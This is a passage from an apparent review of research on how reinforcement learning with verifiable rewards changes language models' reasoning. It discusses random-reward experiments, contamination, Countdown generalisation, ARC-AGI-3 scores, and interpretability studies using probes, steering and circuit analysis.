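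The team then generated problems that no model could have seen. Each is a random arithmetic expression with up to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, its results were unstable and did not reliably improve. Rewarding wrong answers over right ones quickly ruined its performance.

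The comparison is not quite even. The answers are long decimals that the model almost never gets exactly right, so the team gave partial credit for being close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (I've omitted a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.5 earns 0.725. This reward gives the model much more information than an ordinary right-or-wrong mark, so the experiment may overstate the advantage of ordinary correct rewards on new problems.

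Contamination also affects some of the evidence for the sharpening view. When given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed 4 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 word for word, but only 1 of 272 from Minerva and none from AIME 2025. Recall could have raised a Qwen base model's coverage on AIME 2024, where a few problems decide the comparison. Recall is much less likely to explain the base models' lead on Minerva.

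### Disputes over the explanation

Recall can't explain every gain from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains with Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and suggest that strong models do well because they make few mistakes for a random reward to reinforce. They also show that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output less random, so training can reduce variety even when the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

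Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the models could not have recalled. They used two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, the later of which had also trained on a small amount of higher-quality text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of attempts, and both checkpoints then trained on both sets with the same random rewards. Each row below summarises 16 runs.

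| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Average change (points) | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical attempts and rewards, so the number of mistakes in the attempts can't be the only factor. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses. Their most striking figures, such as the 80%, come from the best of many runs, and finding the best run requires the answer key, so the averages better measure what random rewards do by themselves.

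In another of their experiments, a later training checkpoint received random tokens instead of each question. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Because the instruction contains no mathematics, the gain suggests that training mainly affected how readily the model used what it knew.

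Part of the gain in such studies may also come from scoring the starting model too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowered the scores of Qwen base models, so some of the improvement came only from adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model gets a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

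### Three kinds of change

A test on new problems can still be easy if they closely resemble old ones. The number game Countdown illustrates three common kinds of change.

| What changes | Seen in training | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Names or numbers | Make 16 from 2, 2, 3 and 4: 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 | Make 17 from 2, 2, 3 and 5: 2 × 2 × 3 + 5 |
| Size | The same problem | Make 21 from 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5: 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 + 5 |
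| Combination of parts | Division and subtraction, but never division by a difference | Make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8: 8 / (3 − 8 / 3) |

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a model has memorised the answer, but not that it has memorised a solution method. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems. When they rewrote the same problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code, so its choice of method evidently depended on the wording as well as the mathematics.

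Larger problems test whether a model can keep applying a procedure, and new combinations test whether it can arrange familiar operations in an unfamiliar way. Many studies test both at once. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, for instance, the deeper compositions were also longer chains of the same kind.

### Countdown solutions sorted by shape

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two by classifying each Countdown solution by its shape. They replaced the numbers with letters and merged expressions that differ only in order or unnecessary brackets, so that 9 / 3 + 1 and 1 + 9 / 3 both become A / B + C. This gives 18 shapes for puzzles with three numbers and 96 for puzzles with four. They found that 18 of these 114 shapes never appeared in a sample of 10,000 puzzles from a public Countdown dataset, so they generated their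 own puzzles, with about the same number for most shapes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. The table shows the results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. These results exclude unstable training runs.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32 before | Pass@32 after | Accuracy after, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
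| 4 | 0% | 93% | 82% |
| 5 (none in training) | 2% | 68% | 36% |
| 6 (none in training) | 1% | 41% | 10% |

Training carried over to larger puzzles, though less reliably with each added number. On five-number puzzles, the pass@32 score of a model with 7 billion parameters reached 75% during training but fell to 61% by the end.

To test the model on new combinations, the researchers removed A / B + C and 14 larger, related shapes from the training puzzles. Each shape had ten test puzzles, and the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before training and another 1,024 after. The table gives results for four of the removed shapes. In each cell, the first number is how many times the model used the shape correctly on the puzzles made for it, and the second is how many times it used the shape on any puzzle, correctly or not.

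| Removed shape | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A / B + C | 127 of 1,335 | 5,631 of 5,705 |
| A − B / C − D | 27 of 1,782 | 5,078 of 12,831 |
| A / (B / C + D) | 0 of 19 | 438 of 3,918 |
| (A / B + C) / D | 0 of 29 | 21 of 582 |

The untrained model could write most of these shapes but seldom used them where they worked. After training, it used every removed shape correctly more often, including three that it had never used correctly in 10,240 attempts at the relevant puzzles. That is good evidence of new combinations, by the practical standard that both sides of the sharpening dispute accept. However, training may not have excluded the removed shapes completely, because the reward accepts any correct expression and a puzzle made for one shape can sometimes be solved with another. For example, 6 × 2 / 3 and 6 / 3 + 2 both equal 4.

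The range of training puzzles also mattered. All three training runs succeeded with a random half of the shapes, but only one did with 30%. None succeeded without the hardest shapes, because the models learned only to format their answers correctly, which earned a small reward.

### Shapes that remained difficult

Park and colleagues expected a solution to be harder if most of the calculation comes after the main operation. To write A / (B − C / D), for example, a model has to choose division before it has worked out what to divide by. They call this shape right-heavy. A left-heavy solution has the three-number part first, and a balanced one has two numbers on each side of the main operation. The table shows how often the models' answers to four-number puzzles were correct, grouped by the shape of the answer.

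| Main operation and shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division, left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division, right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction, balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction, left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction, right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Balanced shapes were easiest throughout. The extra difficulty of right-heavy shapes is clear only in the smallest model. In the larger models, it is within the variation between runs, and it disappears for subtraction in the largest model.

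A change of notation supports their explanation. When a 3-billion-parameter model had to write each operation before both of its parts, as in div(add(1, 2), 3), left-heavy and right-heavy shapes became about equally hard. In this notation the model has to plan ahead for both.

Formal proofs show signs of the same preference. Park and colleagues studied a 32-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, focusing on proofs that start by splitting the goal in two. In the model's fine-tuning data, 35% of such proofs were right-heavy. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the model's own such proofs were right-heavy on the same theorems, and 13% on a different set. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning was not available, so they used the fine-tuning data for comparison instead. If this interpretation is right, training narrowed the model towards solutions that are easier to write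 from left to right, whether or not they suit the problem.

### Why larger problems go wrong

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a study from September 2026, also tested models on larger problems than they had trained on. The models trained on data-structure tasks of length 5 to 10 and were then tested on tasks of up to length 30. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer tasks, while reinforcement learning held up better. Park and colleagues saw a similar difference in Countdown, although their best supervised version learned from answers without any reasoning.

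Even the models that had practised whole sequences of operations became less accurate as the sequences grew. Rare slips add up over a long sequence, so this drop may not mean that the models misunderstood the operations. A test on larger problems should also report accuracy per step, to separate accumulated slips from misunderstanding.

The study also changed the structure of the problems, for example by making search trees more lopsided. Models trained on whole sequences still performed well, though the benefit of this training depended on how difficult the new structure was. A pilot with tool-calling tasks, where a model has to use other software, gave preliminary evidence that training on whole tasks transfers better there too.

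### From puzzles to mathematics

None of these studies tested whether a loss of variety makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 workshop paper by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of difficult olympiad problems. They tracked changes in its reasoning with a classifier that sorts passages of a trace into nine kinds of move, such as computing, verifying, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking.

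| Training on puzzles | Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 23% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | about 29% |
| The same, with a bonus for unusual correct attempts | 36% |

After reinforcement learning, the model chained more computing and verifying steps together, but it proposed fewer hypotheses and backtracked less. Its pass@32 still rose by 6 points, so the narrowing did not outweigh the benefit of training. A bonus for correct attempts that had low probability under the reference model restored hypothesizing and backtracking, and added another 7 points.

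This suggests that narrowing was harmful, since a model that kept its exploratory moves transferred better. Li, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a different divergence preserved ability outside the training domain. However, the bonus may have helped in another way, such as by keeping more varied methods of calculation, with the return of backtracking only a side effect. A more decisive experiment would restore backtracking alone, or give a similar bonus while suppressing backtracking. The result also comes from one starting model, which could already solve some of the olympiad problems, and pass@32 here doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

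### ARC-AGI-3 and frontier models

Outsiders seldom know what data frontier models were trained on, so test designers usually keep their problems secret. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%.

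In September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models.

The model was the same in both tests, so what it had learned can't explain the 37-point gap. With the standard harness, it may have worked out the rules of some games and then lost track of them over a long series of moves. Failing a game is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't understand the game. The higher score measures the model and the context features together.

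Even the 62.7% is hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. The games in the test were not public, but the format was, and developers had almost six months to prepare models for games of that kind. Success on an unseen game could reflect either a general ability to discover rules or practice on similar games. The scores also don't show whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt, because no one has published a comparison with the same model before that training.

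## What the inside of the model shows about understanding

A stored table of answers can give the same results as a general method of calculation on every problem a tester tries. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its replies in an enormous table. Testing with unfamiliar problems reveals such a table only when it lacks the answers. Some researchers therefore study the calculations inside a model directly, in a field called mechanistic interpretability.

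### Probes, interventions and circuits

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read some property of the text from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. A positive score means the property is present.

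*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly give the current position. Linear probes still recovered the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations almost perfectly, once researchers trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white.

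A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, someone could estimate the day's temperature from the ice-cream sales recorded by a shop's till, although the till never uses temperature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

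Interventions test whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers can switch off a component (ablation), copy in activations from another problem (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering), then check whether the output changes as expected. When researchers altered the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT's activations, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is evidence that it relies on its internal representation of the board.

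In circuit analysis, researchers try to explain the model's whole procedure by working out which components do each step and how they pass results to one another. This method supports the strongest claims but is the hardest to carry out.

### How a small network learned to add

In modular addition, numbers go round a loop, like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 − 113 = 13. They gave it only some of the 12,769 possible sums and never the rule. Beckmann and Queloz explain the result in detail.

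The model soon got every training example right but did badly on unseen sums, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on those unseen sums jumped to nearly 100%. This happened only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that favours simple solutions.

The researchers analysed the parameters and found that the network added numbers by rotation:

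1. It turns each number into an angle. On the slowest circle, 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn. On a circle with frequency k, the angle is k times as large.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles using the standard formulas, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left, which is 1 if c is correct.
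4. It adds up the results from several circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

The total for each answer is therefore:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The trained network used five frequencies. The table shows why one is not enough, using three frequencies chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 2 | k = 9 | k = 33 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
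| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 0.994 | 0.877 | −0.261 | 1.61 |
| 69 | 0.998 | −0.969 | −0.608 | −0.58 |

At k = 2, the wrong answers 14 and 69 score almost as well as 13. The other two frequencies separate them clearly.

To check this account, the researchers ran ablations at several points in training. They switched off the components that performed the rotation, leaving only the memorised answers, and then switched off the memorised answers, leaving only the rotation. The general procedure formed first, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed the procedure while it was forming.

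### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence inside the model.

| Tier | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet |
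| State of the world | Facts about a situation, updated as it changes | Othello-GPT's internal board |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through one compact procedure | The modular addition network |

The Golden Gate Bridge direction became active for mentions of the bridge in various languages and for pictures of it, and reached its strongest values only for that bridge. When researchers held the direction at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

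Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model usually runs several different mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combined an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last two digits (95) and the last digit (5). Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. In studies of logical deduction, researchers found a circuit that handled the logic correctly, but other mechanisms could override it based on how plausible the statements were.

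A model may therefore have a sound procedure and still answer by a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz think this weakens the case for trusting a model based on its correct answers, because those answers don't show which mechanism produced them. Training could also change how often the model uses the sound procedure, without creating or destroying any procedure.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can object that researchers read structure into the activations. An expert could detect jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that simple linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. The second point is weaker, because an earlier analysis found traces of such a layout even in random transformations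 of the moves. Their best reply is that the intervention changed the model's moves in the predicted way, which would not have happened if the structure were a by-product.

A sceptic could also accept all of this evidence but deny that it amounts to understanding. A pocket calculator follows a general procedure for addition too, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) holds that language models reason but don't understand in the philosophically demanding sense, which requires mental states. A defender could answer that the addition network, unlike a calculator, learned its procedure from examples. But that only explains where the procedure came from, which won't satisfy a sceptic who requires mental states.

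Interpretability can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what "understanding" means. Both sides can still ask whether reinforcement learning changes the procedures inside a model or only how the model selects among them.

### Steering a base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to rebuild a trained model's gains inside its base model. They worked in four steps:

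1. They recorded the trained model's activations for each sentence of its reasoning traces.
2. They sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning move with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations using only a few components at a time.
3. For each kind of move, they found a direction in the base model's activations that pushed it towards the trained model's next token.
4. They let the base model write new solutions. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined the kind of move, and the matching direction steered the base model.

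Unlike the hybrid in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the steered model never copies the trained model's tokens. The measure of success is the share of the trained model's gain that steering recovers:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

Three of the nine trained models had the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Steered base | Trained | Share recovered |
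|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three maths benchmarks, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gain for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 8% for the four models with fine-tuning alone. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for fine-tuned models, which matches the average of their results if QwQ-32B is included.

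They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities that its base model already has, while fine-tuning on another model's traces also changes the abilities themselves. Control experiments on two of the reinforcement learning pairs support the first claim. Steering recovered about 77% of the gain with the right directions and 20% to 28% with a random choice of move, while random directions lowered performance. In all four pairs, steering acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens.

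But the trained model still determines where to steer, and its tokens helped to fit the directions and strength of the steering. Some of what it learned may therefore be built into the steering. For the two larger models trained with reinforcement learning, steering recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain on the two harder benchmarks, which leaves much of the improvement unexplained. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for fine-tuned models could reflect a failure to find the right directions.

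The result fits the sharpening view, but it doesn't rule out new ability in the practical sense, because Venhoff and colleagues measured accuracy with only one attempt per problem.

### Internal comparisons across training

Researchers can also study the effect of training by comparing a model's activations at different stages. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) looked for features, meaning recurring patterns in the activations, that a trained model shares with its base model. Most features were shared after both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differed mainly in the few features specific to one model.

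Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect them. The chance that a probe would rank a solution with an arithmetic error above one without stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer (0.93), but hardly at all at the reasoning steps.

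Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors. Their evidence is too limited to support the broader claim in their title. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR, so they had no model from before RLVR to compare with. Accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over the run, which leaves little improvement to explain. In a further check, probes at the best layer averaged 0.983, which left them little room to improve. The experiment also included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the information about errors.

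Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, combined probes with interventions to study long addition in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The important hidden quantity in long addition is the carry. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so 1 carries to the tens. Probes recovered the carries about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after RLVR.

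Dalton then tried to change a carry inside each model, using 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Patching never produced the predicted answer. The other method produced it for 1 pair in the fine-tuned model and 8 in the model trained with RLVR. The models may spread the carry over many activations or use some other procedure, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places. Until an intervention works, the matching probe scores can't show that both models add in the same way.

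### Whether the trace reports the computation

Some of these studies rely on reasoning traces, and a trace may inaccurately describe how the model reached its answer. Dalton cites experiments in which a hint changed a model's answer but the trace never mentioned the hint. This also happens with reasoning models.

Dalton's own results show that traces can nevertheless affect a model's answers. In one test, three checkpoints each gave final answers after reading traces written by themselves or by the others. All three were more accurate with traces from the RLVR model than with traces from the earlier stages. In another test, Dalton blocked the model's attention to one statement at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. Statements that used a carry mattered more after DPO and RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, while repetitions of the question mattered little at any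 stage. DPO had a similar effect to RLVR without a comparable gain in accuracy, so depending more on a statement doesn't by itself make the model more accurate.

A statement can also influence an answer without describing how the model found that answer. When Bangera and Gupta planted an error in an early step, the model still reached the right answer in about 174 solutions. It may have corrected the error in the text or worked around it internally.

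This affects many measurements of variety, because a judge or program that counts the methods in a set of traces counts only those the model writes down. CoT-Pass@K likewise checks whether a written argument is sound, but not whether the model relied on it.

### Do more uniform traces mean fewer procedures inside?

None of these studies measures both the variety of a model's traces and the number of procedures inside it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It estimates how much each connection between a model's components contributes to the output, then uses entropy to measure how varied those contributions are. The table shows its results on GSM8K for three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

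| Model | Later training | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO | 0.137 | 0.323 |
| Mistral | PPO | 0.169 | 0.266 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Internal activity usually became more varied after reinforcement learning, while DPO had a weaker and less consistent effect. This doesn't refute the idea that narrower output means fewer procedures, because the entropy of connection strengths doesn't count procedures. The modular addition network used five frequencies to carry out one procedure. The comparison also began with fine-tuned models, which may already have lost variety, and it didn't measure the variety of their traces.

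A model can also keep a procedure that it no longer uses. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study in which DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining but left it in place. Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments suggest something similar for reinforcement learning, though they tested only the model's output.

An experiment could settle the question for a simple task such as addition. One way to add 398 and 257 is column by column, with carries. Another is to round 398 up to 400, add 257 and subtract 2. A program can recognise either method in a trace, and each has its own hidden quantity, the carry or the correction of 2. The experiment would have four steps:

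1. Start with a model that often uses both methods.
2. Find the activations that hold each hidden quantity, and confirm this by intervention. Changing the correction from 2 to 3, for example, should change the answer from 655 to 654.
3. Train the model with RLVR until one method dominates its traces.
4. Write the first step of the rarer method for the model, let it finish, and repeat the intervention.

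| The model finishes the rarer method | The intervention still works | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It kept the procedure but seldom chooses it |
| Yes | No | It now reaches the answer in another way |
| No | – | Training damaged the procedure |

The same experiment could detect when a model writes varied traces but uses a single procedure. If changing the carry also changed the answers in traces that describe rounding, the answers would depend on column addition whichever method the model wrote down.

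Dalton's failed attempts to control carries suggest that step 2 would be the hardest. A first version might therefore need a much smaller model, such as the transformer that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained from scratch. Its result might not hold for large models, and checking this might be difficult, since even Zhang, Hao and colleagues lacked the memory to extend their simpler measurements beyond 7 billion parameters.
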